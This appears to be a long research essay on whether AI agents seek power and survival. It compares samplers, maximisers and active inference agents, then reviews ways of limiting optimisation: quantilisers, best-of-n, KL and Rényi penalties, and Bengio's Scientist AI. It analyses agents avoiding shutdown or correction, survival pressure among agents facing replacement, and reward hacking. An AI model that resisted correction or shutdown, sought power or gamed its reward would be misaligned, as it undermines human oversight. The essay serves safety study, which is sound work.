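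Suppose one position lets an agent rule out an outcome, and another lets it raise the probability of an outcome. An agent that dislikes only one outcome, with a utility of 0 for that outcome and 1 for the rest, gets an expected utility of 1 from the first position, by ruling out the outcome it dislikes, and 0.917 from the second. An agent that likes only one outcome gets 0.111 from the first position and 0.25 from the second. Which position is more powerful therefore depends on the agent's goals. A sampler's preference between the two positions reverses in the same way if its temperature is low enough.

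The prediction becomes stronger when an agent has a realistic chance of near-absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every maximiser would find such power attractive unless its alternatives were already good or it had to give up a lot to try. He thinks instrumental convergence may be of little use for predicting what agents will do in a world of many powerful rivals, where none can hope for such control. How often a sampler sought such power would depend on its temperature and on how many of its plans led to it.

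### More choices without more survival

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to study an imaginary superintelligence called Sia, who has randomly selected desires and maximises expected utility. He finds that Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards choices that lead to more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or better technology.

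The bias towards further choices comes from the number of outcomes each option leaves available, as in the ten-outcome example. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize each day for many days, and taking one ends the game. Only one plan takes the prize on the first day and all the others begin by waiting, so she waits unless she happens to want the first prize most.

But more choices do not always mean a better chance of survival. In one example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. If she can play up to nine rounds, she has ten possible plans, and nine of them begin with Russian roulette. If each plan is equally likely to be her favourite, she will probably play. Gallow concludes that whether an agent protects its life depends on the details of the decision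 it faces.

This reflects our ignorance of Sia's desires, and she takes the safe option if she values survival highly enough. A sampler at a very high temperature actually behaves this way. It picks almost evenly among the ten plans, so it plays roulette about nine times in ten even if it values survival. "Keeping options open" therefore describes what samplers do more accurately than "self-preservation", although the two coincide when shutdown would close the options.

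Power-seeking plans may also be less predictable, in which case the bias towards leaving less to chance counts against them. In a forum comment on a draft of the paper, Gallow wrote that he had no idea which of these two biases would have the larger effect in a particular decision. A sampler's bias against unpredictable plans weakens as its temperature rises.

Gallow also criticises models that ignore how an outcome comes about. An agent that wants to calculate the digits of pi may dislike interrupting its work to acquire more computers. This matters for samplers as well as maximisers, since both can give such a plan a low score.

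Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that they do not prove anyone will build an agent that seeks power over people. They note that an aligned agent might protect itself for good reasons, as a mapmaking robot should, and that a system seems less worrying if it is retargetable over its actions but not over final outcomes. They do not yet see how to apply the theorem to environments with infinitely many states that the agent can only partly observe. They also acknowledge that their forecast about trained agents relies on the speculation that different rewards would give agents different internal goals.

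A brief literature search found no experiment that compares sampling and maximising agents on tasks with an off switch or resources to acquire. The results on Pac-Man and *Montezuma's Revenge* are mathematical arguments about what agents would do. A basic test looks feasible, since researchers can already make the same network a sampler or a maximiser by changing its objective. They could vary the temperature T and the number k of outcomes that require the agent to stay on, then check whether the agent begins to favour shutdown near the predicted point, where shutdown's utility advantage equals T ln k.

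## Survival, curiosity and resources in active inference agents

The theorems on retargetable agents do not settle whether active inference agents seek survival and resources, because these agents also score how varied and informative the future will be. Leventov thinks it is already clear that they do. In *The two conceptions of Active Inference*, he writes that active inference, as a general theory of agents, "exactly equals instrumental convergence".

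### Persisting and trying to persist

This reading starts from the free energy principle, which describes physical systems that keep their form over time. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* lists its assumptions: the system and its surroundings follow fixed laws plus random noise, the probability of finding them in each state stays constant in the long run, and a boundary of sensors and actuators, called a Markov blanket, separates the inside of the system from the outside. Such a system tends to return to its most probable states after a disturbance, as a cold animal shivers until it is warm. An observer can therefore describe it *as if* it minimised surprisal. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) calls this "self-evidencing": the system gathers evidence for the model of itself that it embodies.

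The description implies very little about planning. A marble in a shaken bowl spends most of its time near the bottom and rolls back whenever the shaking lifts it, but it takes none of the precautions that instrumental convergence concerns, such as preventing somebody from removing the bowl.

Leventov himself separates the theory of agents from the architecture, which consists of Bayesian belief updating, planning by inference and a preference distribution, P\*. He notes that the two are easy to confuse because they share the same mathematics. But an engineer can use the architecture to build an agent that does not persist. If P\* gives a probability of 0.99 to being off once a job is finished, the agent has a strong reason to finish the job and switch itself off. "Exactly equals" is too strong for engineered agents, because their preferences largely determine whether they try to survive.

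The description can turn into a drive if an agent learns its preferences from its own experience. Kiefer points out that active inference does not require a separate preference distribution, and that in some versions the model that predicts observations also supplies the preferences. Such an agent prefers what it usually observes, and it has never observed itself switched off, so it has a survival goal that nobody wrote. If it has made 1,000 observations, all while running, and adds one imaginary observation of "on" and one of "off" to avoid zero probabilities, then being off has a probability of 1/1,002. This is a penalty of 6.9 nats for every step it expects to spend off.

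### Staying on when "off" is the favourite

The entropy term can keep an agent running even when it prefers to be off. In the ten-outcome example, switching off has a utility of 2 and each of the other nine outcomes has a utility of 0. If P\* is proportional to exp(utility), switching off has a preferred probability of 0.451 and each of the others has 0.061.

Suppose the agent can see which outcome occurs, so that ambiguity is zero and expected free energy is just the KL divergence from P\*. Suppose also that it expects to land in any of the nine other outcomes with equal probability if it stays on. Its two plans have these scores, where lower is better:

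- switching off: ln(1/0.451) = 0.797
- staying on: ln((1/9)/0.061) = 0.599

The agent stays on, although it prefers switching off to any other single outcome by a factor of more than seven. An expected utility maximiser with utility ln P\* would switch off, because its expected utility is −0.797 for switching off and −2.797 for staying on. The active inference agent adds the entropy of the outcome, ln 9 or 2.197, to the value of staying on, which raises it to −0.600. Because the agent will see the outcome, this entropy equals the information it expects to gain.

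The result depends on the agent being unable to choose which of the nine outcomes occurs. If it could choose one, that plan would score 2.797 and the agent would switch off instead. A maximiser with other goals stays on because it can then choose among outcomes, whereas this agent stays on for variety it cannot control. It also needs at least eight equally likely outcomes to stay on. With eight, staying on would score 0.717, but with seven it would score 0.851 and the agent would switch off.

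The agent's choice also changes if it can randomise. If it switches off with probability 0.451 and otherwise stays on, it matches P\* perfectly and scores zero. It does the same if it samples a plan with probability proportional to exp(−G), where G is the plan's expected free energy, because exp(−0.797) is 0.451. Multiplying both scores by 10 before sampling makes the choice more deterministic and reduces the chance of shutdown to 12 percent.

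Sharpening the preferences has the opposite effect. In the table, the temperature used to build P\* varies, and the agent always takes the plan with the lower score.

| Temperature of P\* | Preferred probability of off | Score for switching off | Score for staying on | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.232 | 1.461 | 0.264 | Stay on |
| 1 | 0.451 | 0.797 | 0.599 | Stay on |
| 0.9 | 0.506 | 0.681 | 0.706 | Switch off |
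| 0.5 | 0.858 | 0.153 | 1.955 | Switch off |

In this set-up, the agent switches off exactly when P\* gives that outcome a probability above one half. As with the Boltzmann sampler, this means the utility advantage of switching off must exceed T ln k, where k is the number of other outcomes the agent distinguishes.

*Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* presents the same entropy term as an advantage because it keeps the agent flexible and discourages it from committing too early. That is sensible when a robot is choosing a route, but the term could also discourage an agent from shutting down, since shutdown is a commitment too.

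### What information is worth

Information gain can motivate an agent to acquire sensors, data and time for experiments. Suppose a hidden fact is equally likely to be true or false. A sensor that is right 60 percent of the time provides 0.020 nats of information about it, and one that is right 90 percent of the time provides 0.368 nats. The better sensor is therefore worth an extra 0.348 nats to an active inference agent, even if the fact will never affect anything else.

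Curiosity can also reverse a decision to shut down. At temperature 0.5, switching off scores 1.80 nats better than staying on. Suppose the agent could also answer some unrelated yes-or-no questions, but only by staying on, and that P\* favours no particular answer over having no answer. Each question is worth 0.693 nats if both answers are equally likely, so three of them are enough to keep the agent on.

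This motive fades as the agent learns, because a second look at a known fact provides no information. The motive returns if the fact can change, so a stockroom that other people use may be worth checking every day.

*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) tries to explain the standard list of instrumental goals with two motives, curiosity and empowerment. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what happens to it. An agent that can reliably reach any of nine rooms has an empowerment of ln 9, and an agent that is switched off has zero. Kapelko attributes resource acquisition and freedom from interference to empowerment, and self-preservation to both motives. Self-improvement and better technology can come from either one.

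The paper calls this evidence "empirical" but reports no experiment. It shows that six familiar goals fit into two broad categories, which is much weaker than showing that an agent with these motives would pursue those goals. Kapelko's curiosity motive rewards prediction error, so it would keep an agent watching a screen of random static, whereas expected free energy would not.

Empowerment also differs from the entropy term. Kiefer repeats an earlier claim that empowerment is a special case of active inference when all plans are equally risky. But empowerment subtracts any uncertainty that remains once the agent has chosen its actions, whereas the risk term rewards that uncertainty. If the agent in the ten-outcome example stays on but its actions don't affect which outcome follows, its possible outcomes are more varied but it gains no empowerment.

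### A test with food and death

In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) tested survival and resource-seeking in a simulation. Their agent lives on a grid of 25 squares with food sources in two opposite corners. It loses one unit of energy per step, gains 15 when it finds food, can store at most 30, and dies at zero. It can tell whether a source has food only by standing on it. P\* is uniform over all positions and energy levels except death, which has a low probability.

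The agent settled beside one food source and stayed there. It had not been given a preference for food, so food was valuable to it only as a means. The formulas suggest that it stayed so close because being on a source lowers both ambiguity and risk. Away from both sources, the agent receives two meaningless sensor readings, with an ambiguity of 1.386 nats. On a source, one reading becomes exact and the ambiguity falls to 0.693. If the agent looked at the source one step earlier, there is also an 80 percent chance that nothing has changed, and the remaining doubt about its next energy level lowers the risk term by 0.500. The sum of ambiguity and risk is then about 1.19 nats lower for each such step on the source than for a step elsewhere, even before hunger matters.

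Mylonas and Moreno-Bote also made the agent's choices more deterministic by raising their inverse temperature from 0.5 to 10. The agent survived longer and explored less. The entropy of its position fell from 2.7 to 0.7 nats, equivalent to going from using 15 squares equally to using two equally. This fits the ten-outcome calculation, in which a more deterministic choice also kept the agent running.

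An agent that follows the maximum occupancy principle has no preferences and maximises the variety of its future actions. When it had a similar lifespan to the active inference agent, it travelled between the food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, compared with 3.8 for active inference. It also avoided death, because a dead agent has only one action left and therefore no variety. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022), a simulated mouse built on the same principle lured a cat around an obstacle to reach the food behind it, without any reward for eating or surviving.

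That earlier work also includes a proof that, in a deterministic world with an endless, discounted future, its expected free energy agent is equivalent to a reward maximiser that earns 1 for every step it is alive and 0 once it is dead. This makes sense if P\* treats all living states alike. Each plan leads to known states, so there is no entropy to reward, and the agent can do better only by staying alive.

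These agents show that active inference can produce strong self-preservation and attachment to a resource. However, the designers made death improbable under P\*, so the results are not evidence that self-preservation appears unprompted. The grid also contained no off switch and no person with a competing claim to the food.

Kiefer raises another problem with how such simulations represent death. The maximum occupancy agent avoids death because the programmer made death a single state with no variety. Physically, a dying organism breaks down into its surroundings, a state of higher entropy, so an agent that sought only entropy should seek death. To avoid that result, the model has to treat the agent as separate from its environment.

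Expected free energy is sensitive to a similar choice. When outcomes are discrete, risk and ambiguity are never negative, so no step can lower the total. If the programmer stops counting at death, an agent can end with a lower total by dying early. If death adds a large enough penalty, the agent avoids it. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote note that the value assigned to death determines how cautious their agent is.

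### Claims that active inference is safer

Wen's *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (2025) makes the most direct case for active inference as a safety measure. It proposes a hierarchy of agents built on large language models. The agents write their beliefs and preferences as sentences people can read. Higher agents pass preferences down to lower ones, with human values at the top, and errors in a lower agent cannot spread without a higher agent's approval. Wen also argues that the drive to minimise surprise gives these agents a "natural" aversion to risk and makes them corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction.

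Preferences written as readable sentences would be an improvement on tables of numbers, provided the sentences govern what the agents do. Wen warns that models trained on written principles may learn to produce safe-sounding text that has little to do with their behaviour, and lists doubts about the transparency of language among the challenges to the proposal.

The argument from surprise is weaker. The paraglider example showed that an active inference agent may choose a gamble over a better certain result. Corrigibility does not follow either, because an agent can reduce the surprise of being corrected by learning from the correction or by preventing it. If P\* gives corrections a probability of 0.01, each one carries 4.6 nats of surprise, which gives the agent a reason to avoid them. If the probability is raised to 0.2, an agent that is never corrected has a risk of 0.223 nats and one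 that is corrected a fifth of the time has a risk of zero, so the agent may provoke corrections it does not need. The designer has to specify a preference for the agent to be corrected *when it has made a mistake*, and the agent has to recognise its mistakes.

Wen predicts that the agents will manage their computing budgets, form coalitions and build reputations that help them bargain for resources, and does not claim that the design avoids instrumental convergence. In the paper's example of self-preservation, an agent whose colour model has a 12 percent error recommends gradual updates to protect its 92 percent accuracy on shapes. That may be good advice, but the agent is also arguing for limits on its own correction. Wen wants researchers to watch for survival strategies among obsolete agents that face replacement. Even if no agent has a survival goal, a system that keeps creating and replacing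 agents will tend to retain those that are good at staying in use.

As safeguards, Wen would require agents to state their instrumental goals in plain language and to keep records that people can audit. Wen describes the paper as conceptual and its predictions as hypothetical. Wen also proposes adding measures of safety, such as how agents respond to human feedback mid-task, to a benchmark of visual puzzles, but reports no results.

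*Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* describes another source of caution. When its agent chooses a plan, a complexity term penalises predictions that depart from its learned model, which is supposed to discourage speculative plans. But the penalty is zero whenever the predictions match the model. The term therefore discourages the agent from predicting better results than its model supports, while a drastic plan incurs no penalty if the model gives it a high probability of success. This paper, too, does not compare its method with others.

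Bounded preferences offer a better argument. Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, suggests that a "paperclip stabilizer" might be less threatening than a paperclip maximiser. Homeostatic goals, which keep a quantity near a target, don't reward an agent for producing ever more of it. Matching a distribution can also give the agent a stopping point. Suppose P\* assigns a 99 percent probability to having the right number of paperclips. An agent that expects a 95 percent chance of success has a risk of 0.041, so it has reason to take precautions. At 99 percent the risk is zero, and at 99.9 percent it rises to 0.007. Unlike Bostrom's maximiser, this agent has no reason to make success more certain than 99 percent.

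This advantage is limited. The precautions that raise the chance of success from 95 to 99 percent could include preventing people from taking the paperclips or switching the agent off. A sharper P\* moves the stopping point closer to certainty. The information term also gives the agent a reason to keep checking its count, since a perfect recount is worth 0.056 nats when the agent is 99 percent sure. Kiefer acknowledges that a homeostatic objective could make a system "want" to avoid death, because its destruction would usually follow states far outside its preferred range.

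Kiefer's main argument in that essay is philosophical. Kiefer holds that living things maximise entropy within the limits set by their bodies and knowledge, and that random fluctuations in their physical parts help produce their actions. Digital computers suppress such fluctuations so that programs run reliably. Kiefer concludes that digital agents have no genuine motivation or values, even when their software minimises free energy, and that "deep" alignment with people would require hardware whose physical dynamics carry out the agent's reasoning directly. On this view, such an agent could revise even its deepest goals and would not necessarily cling to its own survival, because life's basic tendency is towards change.

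If Kiefer is right, the argument offers no reassurance about any of the software agents described so far, because they all run on digital computers. It also doesn't explain their behaviour. The agent on the grid stayed beside its food whether or not it wanted anything. Kiefer describes how a system that predicts text could learn to take control of resources to make its inputs easier to predict, and notes that this is politely called "active inference".

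If an agent could revise its deepest goals, its designers could also no longer rely on the preferences they gave it. Kiefer presents entropic motivation as necessary for genuine alignment but accepts that it is not enough for agreement on particular values, since by this standard plankton are deeply aligned with humans. Kiefer reports no experiment and advises great caution about building complex synthetic life.

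## Designs that limit how hard a system optimises

An agent that samples its plans picks the most extreme plan less often than a maximiser does. This could make it safer even if it still seeks resources, because plans that exploit a mistake in the objective tend to be extreme. To compare designs, let D be a base distribution that people trust, such as the distribution of plans that careful human workers would produce for the same task. If the system chooses plan a with probability S(a), then it is S(a)/D(a) times as likely to choose that plan as the workers are.

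Each plan may also have a hidden cost c(a), zero or positive, that the objective leaves out. If the ratio never exceeds m, then

Σ S(a) · c(a) ≤ m · Σ D(a) · c(a).

The system's expected hidden cost is therefore at most m times the workers', even if nobody knows what the hidden costs are. No smaller factor can be guaranteed, because the whole cost might fall on a plan whose ratio is m. A maximiser chooses one plan with certainty, so if the workers would choose that plan one time in a million, its ratio is a million.

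### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the quantiliser to limit this ratio. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a compromise between a human and an expected utility maximiser. It works as follows:

1. Rank all plans by their expected utility under the stated objective.
2. Starting from the best, keep plans until their total base probability reaches q.
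3. Choose one of the kept plans at random, giving each a probability of D(a)/q.

If the last plan would take the total past q, only the part of its probability that fits is counted.

For example, four plans have base probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, and utilities of 1, 2, 3 and 10. With q = 0.1, the quantiliser keeps the two plans with the highest utility and chooses them with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Its expected utility is 4.4, compared with 1.64 for the base distribution and 10 for a maximiser. If the plan with utility 10 turns out to be a disaster that the objective failed to penalise, the quantiliser chooses it 20 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the base distribution and 100 percent for the maximiser.

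Every kept plan has a probability of at most D(a)/q and every other plan has a probability of zero, so no plan is more than 1/q times as likely as it is under D. Setting m = 1/q in the inequality above then proves the guarantee that the expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of the base. The same bound applies to the probability of a particular harm if the cost is 1 for plans that cause it and 0 for the rest. With q = 0.01, a harm that the workers would cause one time in a million happens at most one time in ten thousand.

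Taylor also proved that no other design with the same limit on the ratio achieves higher expected utility. The quantiliser gives the best plans as much probability as the limit allows before it gives any to worse ones.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) considers objectives that can leave out benefits as well as harms. If half of the workers' plans have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden harm of 100, the average hidden effect is zero, but a quantiliser with q = 0.5 might keep only the harmful half. When hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only pure imitation of the base has a guarantee. When hidden harms are limited but hidden benefits are not, either imitation or maximisation has the best guarantee, depending on the numbers.

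Carey also tested quantilisers on three games in which the stated reward differed from the true one. In one, a simulated robot was supposed to hop forward, but the stated reward measured how far it leaned, and a reinforcement learning agent leaned forward and fell over. Quantilisers trained on the highest-scoring human demonstrations earned more true reward than the reinforcement learning agents in all three games. However, imitating all the demonstrations worked somewhat better than quantilising in two of the games, including video pinball, the only one where the theory offered a guarantee. A quantiliser clearly beat imitation only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01. The tests show that maximising a poor objective is a bad idea, but they give much weaker support for choosing quantilising over imitation.

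*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes a related design for cases where some reward readings are false. The agent visits every state, then settles in one chosen at random from those that read above a threshold. For example, 100 of 10,000 states might be worth nothing but always read 1, while the other readings are accurate and spread evenly between 0 and 1. A maximiser would settle in one of the 100 false states. With a threshold of 0.9, the agent would also have about 990 accurately read states to choose from, so it would end up in a false one only about 9 percent of the time.

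### Best-of-n sampling

A simpler method draws n plans from the base distribution D and uses the one with the highest score. The system can choose plan a only if a is among the n draws, which happens with probability at most n · D(a). The method therefore makes any plan at most n times as likely as it is under D, so best-of-100 has the same limit as a quantiliser with q = 0.01. Its choices rank slightly lower by score, at the 99.0th percentile on average compared with the 99.5th for the quantiliser.

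Researchers often calculate the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model with the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 3.6 nats for n = 100. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares this formula with exact values and finds that the true divergence levels off when n is large relative to the number of possible outputs. With ten equally likely outputs, for example, it cannot exceed ln 10, or 2.3 nats.

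Best-of-n is also a practical way to approximate a quantiliser. The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests training a language model on human writing, prompting it to describe how a good person would carry out a task, and keeping the best of several answers. The computation required grows quickly, since finding a one-in-a-million answer takes about a million samples.

### Why exponential weighting has no fixed limit

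Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train language models, usually has the same kind of objective as GRPO, average reward minus a KL penalty, here with weight T. The best policy, which is also the target of a GFlowNet method such as FlowRL, is

S(a) = D(a) · exp(r(a)/T) / Z,

where r(a) is the reward and Z is the average of exp(r/T) under the base.

Dividing by D(a) gives a ratio of exp(r(a)/T)/Z. If all rewards lie between r_min and r_max, Z is at least exp(r_min/T), so the ratio is at most

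exp((r_max − r_min)/T).

With a reward range of 5, the limit is 148 at a temperature of 1 and about 22,000 at a temperature of 0.5. If the rewards have no upper bound, the only limit is that no probability can exceed one.

The table shows what happens to a harmful plan with a base probability of one in a million when its reward is too high and every other plan has a reward of 0.

| Reward of the harmful plan | Its probability at T = 1 | Its probability at T = 2 |
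|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00015 | 0.00001 |
| 10 | 0.022 | 0.00015 |
| 14 | 0.546 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 0.998 | 0.022 |

A quantiliser with q = 0.01 and best-of-100 sampling would both choose the plan with a probability of 0.0001 in every row. They use only the ranking of the plans, so a greatly exaggerated reward does no more damage than a slightly exaggerated one. The size of the error does matter in an exponential policy. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, points out that the odds between two outputs equal their base odds multiplied by the exponential of the reward gap divided by the temperature.

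*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily designers can miss such an error. In its setup, a base model occasionally produces bad outputs, and an automated judge overrates them. If bad outputs have a probability of 0.001 and a true score of −1, and the judge scores them 1 and good outputs 0, the judge's mean squared error on samples from the base model is only 0.004. Yet after training at a temperature of 0.1, the model produces bad outputs 96 percent of the time.

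One proposal is to have experts label outputs that the trained model might come to favour, rather than typical outputs of the original model, and to use those labels to correct the judge before training. If there are 100 different bad outputs and each label corrects the judge only on the output it is attached to, the accompanying theorem implies that even 70,000 labels on ordinary samples would, with 95 percent probability, leave a model that produces bad outputs at least 72 percent of the time. With the proposed method, about 1,540 labels would be enough to correct the judge on every bad output with the same probability. In experiments on clinical notes and on flattery, the method also reduced reward hacking, meaning high scores for poor work, while labelling ordinary samples did not. The theory assumes that the true reward is fairly close to the judge's, which designers usually cannot check.

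Changing the base during training also weakens the penalty. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026), replacing the original model with the latest one k times has the same optimum as a single run with the penalty divided by k. Ten rounds at a temperature of 1 therefore have the same optimum as one round at 0.1. In the paper's experiments, the resets still gave a higher true reward than a single run, which the paper attributes to how training proceeds rather than to its optimum. Changing the base weakens a quantiliser in the same way, because taking the best tenth of the best tenth leaves only the best hundredth of the original base.

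### Heavy-tailed errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked when a KL penalty protects against errors in the reward. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential. Incomes and financial returns are common examples.

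If the measured reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, a policy can provably have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. One such policy raises the probability of rewards above a very high threshold t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average reward, but the policy departs from the base policy so rarely that the KL divergence is tiny.

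The table shows this construction with c = 10 for a base policy under which the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³. The table also includes the Rényi divergence of order 2, which is the logarithm of the average of S(a)/D(a) under S and gives more weight to large ratios.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding it | KL divergence | Rényi divergence, order 2 | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
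| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.2 | 10⁵ |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 13.8 | 10⁹ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 18.4 | 10¹³ |

The policy's KL divergence from the base shrinks even as the policy makes some outputs trillions of times more likely. If the reward's heavy tail comes from its error and the true utility is light-tailed, these policies achieve no more true utility than the base as the KL divergence approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

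The result is much better when the error and the true utility are independent and both light-tailed, and the true utility has no upper bound. The weight exp(U/T) then splits into exp(V/T) · exp(X/T), so training favours high true utility whatever the error is. As the penalty weakens, the true utility grows without limit. Without independence, this can fail even if the measure is right on average at every level of true utility. In one counterexample, the measure is noisy for mediocre outputs and exact for the rest. The highest scores then go mostly to mediocre outputs that the measure happens to overrate, and selecting for them yields no gain.

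Kwa and colleagues also studied choosing at random from all outputs whose score exceeds a threshold, as a quantiliser does. If the errors in the score are independent of true utility and sufficiently heavy-tailed, average true utility falls back to that of the base distribution as the threshold rises. A quantiliser with a very small q can therefore stay within its guaranteed limit on expected harm and still achieve no improvement over the base distribution.

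To test whether real reward models have heavy tails, researchers used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, and therefore light-tailed. A search for high-scoring texts found one that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but Llama was extremely unlikely to write it. Changing Llama to write that text 1 percent of the time would add 13.4 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

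This suggests that light tails are typical of such models, though two small reward models and an incomplete search are not conclusive evidence. The result is also hard to reconcile with other researchers' finding that true quality does fall when training pushes too hard against a learned reward. Kwa and colleagues think that errors and true utility are probably not independent in practice. They also caution that the catastrophic policies are not the only high-scoring ones, so training may not find them. A bounded reward rules them out but introduces new distortions. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to limit a loss once it passed the cap.

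*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also proves that the tail of the gap between the measure and the goal determines how badly optimisation goes wrong. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the KL penalty with a Rényi penalty. It proves that a fixed Rényi budget keeps the reward finite for a family of heavy tails, though this family excludes tails as heavy as the one in the table. It also derives limits on how fast best-of-n scores grow with n. In experiments with artificial heavy tails and with attacks on the reward model, Rényi penalties kept the measured reward closer to the true one than KL did.

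As its order approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes the KL divergence, which is RLHF's usual penalty. As its order goes to infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two distributions' probabilities, and a quantiliser limits this ratio. A quantiliser is therefore at the strict end of this range of penalties, and RLHF's usual penalty is at the lenient end.

### Weaknesses of the quantiliser

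The quantiliser's guarantee is only as good as its base distribution. If the workers would cause a disaster one time in a hundred, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 may cause it every time. In practice, the base would be a model trained on human behaviour, and the model can introduce errors of its own. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* warns that a model asked to imitate a good and very capable biologist might imitate one who invents something with dangerous side effects, or a deceptive AI pretending to be a biologist.

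The post also argues that a quantiliser can become more powerful only by becoming more dangerous. If the workers would solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry one time in a million, a quantiliser needs a q of about one in a million to find their solution reliably. At that q, a harm they would cause one time in a million may also become certain. Quantilising is most useful when good plans are much more common than terrible ones in the base distribution.

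Risk also accumulates over repeated choices. A hundred decisions, each with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of harm, together have about a 1 percent chance of causing harm. The problem is worse when the harm comes from a combination of steps. If the workers would take each of six steps one time in ten, they would complete the whole sequence one time in a million. A quantiliser that applies q = 0.1 at every step may complete it every time, because it can make each step ten times as likely.

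A designer can avoid this by quantilising whole plans, which limits the probability of the same sequence to one in 100,000. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops a version for Markov decision processes in which the hidden cost is a penalty added to the reward. It gives an algorithm that finds the policy in polynomial time, so the computation is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. The drawback is that the system has one allowance for the whole plan instead of a new one at every step.

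Another objection is that a system content with good results might get them by building a maximiser. MIRI replies that a quantiliser will rarely do this if building a maximiser is very unlikely under the base distribution. That is correct, but programmers now delegate work to AI agents every day, so a base distribution drawn from their behaviour might include this kind of plan quite often. How to train a quantiliser is also an open problem, according to a reply in Forethought's newsletter.

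### Aiming for a target

Aspiration-based designs give the agent a target, or a range of acceptable values, instead of something to maximise. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent whose target can cover several quantities at once, such as parcels delivered and energy used. The agent has to meet this target on average.

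The algorithm works out which averages are achievable from each state, then passes the target forward so that it stays achievable. For example, a delivery robot has a target of 50 parcels on average. Traffic will be light or heavy with equal probability, and the robot can average anything from 20 to 100 parcels in light traffic and from 0 to 40 in heavy traffic. It can meet its target by aiming for 70 in light traffic and 30 in heavy traffic. If traffic is light and one road yields 80 parcels and another 40, the robot averages 70 by taking the first road with a probability of three quarters. When the target covers several quantities, the achievable averages form a shape instead of an interval, and Dima and colleagues approximate it with simplices, which generalise triangles to any number of dimensions.

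Usually, many policies meet the target, so the agent can use safety criteria to choose between them. One natural criterion is to prefer the policy that gives the agent the least influence over its surroundings. Choosing this way could weaken the argument from retargetability, which covers agents that choose by expected utility alone. A target also gives the agent a stopping point, as bounded preferences do.

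The algorithm guarantees that the agent meets its target, but the safety criteria are heuristics. An agent with a target of 50 parcels on average could choose a plan that delivers 100 half the time and causes a crash the other half, unless the target or the criteria exclude crashes. The design also has no trusted base distribution, so it does not limit how much more likely a harmful plan becomes. If an ambitious target can be met only with a great deal of power, every policy that meets it will involve acquiring that power.

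### Instrumental goals under a limit

A limit on the ratio restrains a behaviour only if it is rare under the base distribution. If 5 percent of the workers' plans involve acquiring more computing power, and those plans score best, then with q = 0.01 every plan the quantiliser keeps may be one of them. People save money, protect their jobs and keep their options open, so any base distribution drawn from human behaviour will include much behaviour that serves instrumental goals. With a uniform base, quantilisers are among the retargetable procedures that Turner and Tadepalli studied. MIRI expects a quantiliser to be less likely to seize control of resources, but only if such plans are bizarre under the base distribution.

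The guarantee also assumes that a plan does the same harm whoever carries it out. A worker who tried to take over a company's computers would probably fail, but a more capable system following the same plan might succeed. An estimate of the hidden harm based on the workers' record would then be too low, and multiplying it by 1/q would not give a valid limit.

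## Predictors with no stake in outcomes: Bengio's Scientist AI

A quantiliser still has a goal, and its safety comes from limiting how strongly it pursues that goal. Yoshua Bengio, one of the inventors of GFlowNets, proposes a system with no goal, called Scientist AI. It would estimate how likely statements are to be true, but it would not act or have a stake in which answer turned out to be right. In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it.

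### From sampling explanations to predicting without acting

GFlowNets can build explanations as well as molecules. Let H be a hypothesis and D the observed data. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability P(H | D) is proportional to

P(H) · P(D | H),

the prior probability of the hypothesis times the probability it gives to the data. A GFlowNet with this product as its reward samples each hypothesis in proportion to its posterior probability. Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (2024), suggested a prior proportional to 2^(−L), where L is the length of the hypothesis in bits, so that simpler explanations start ahead. Suppose a coin lands heads eight times in a row. "The coin is fair" takes 3 bits to write, and "the coin always lands heads" takes 6. The fair coin gets a reward of 1/8 × 1/256 = 1/2,048 and the biased coin gets 1/64 × 1 = 32/2,048, so the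 GFlowNet proposes the biased coin 32 times out of 33.

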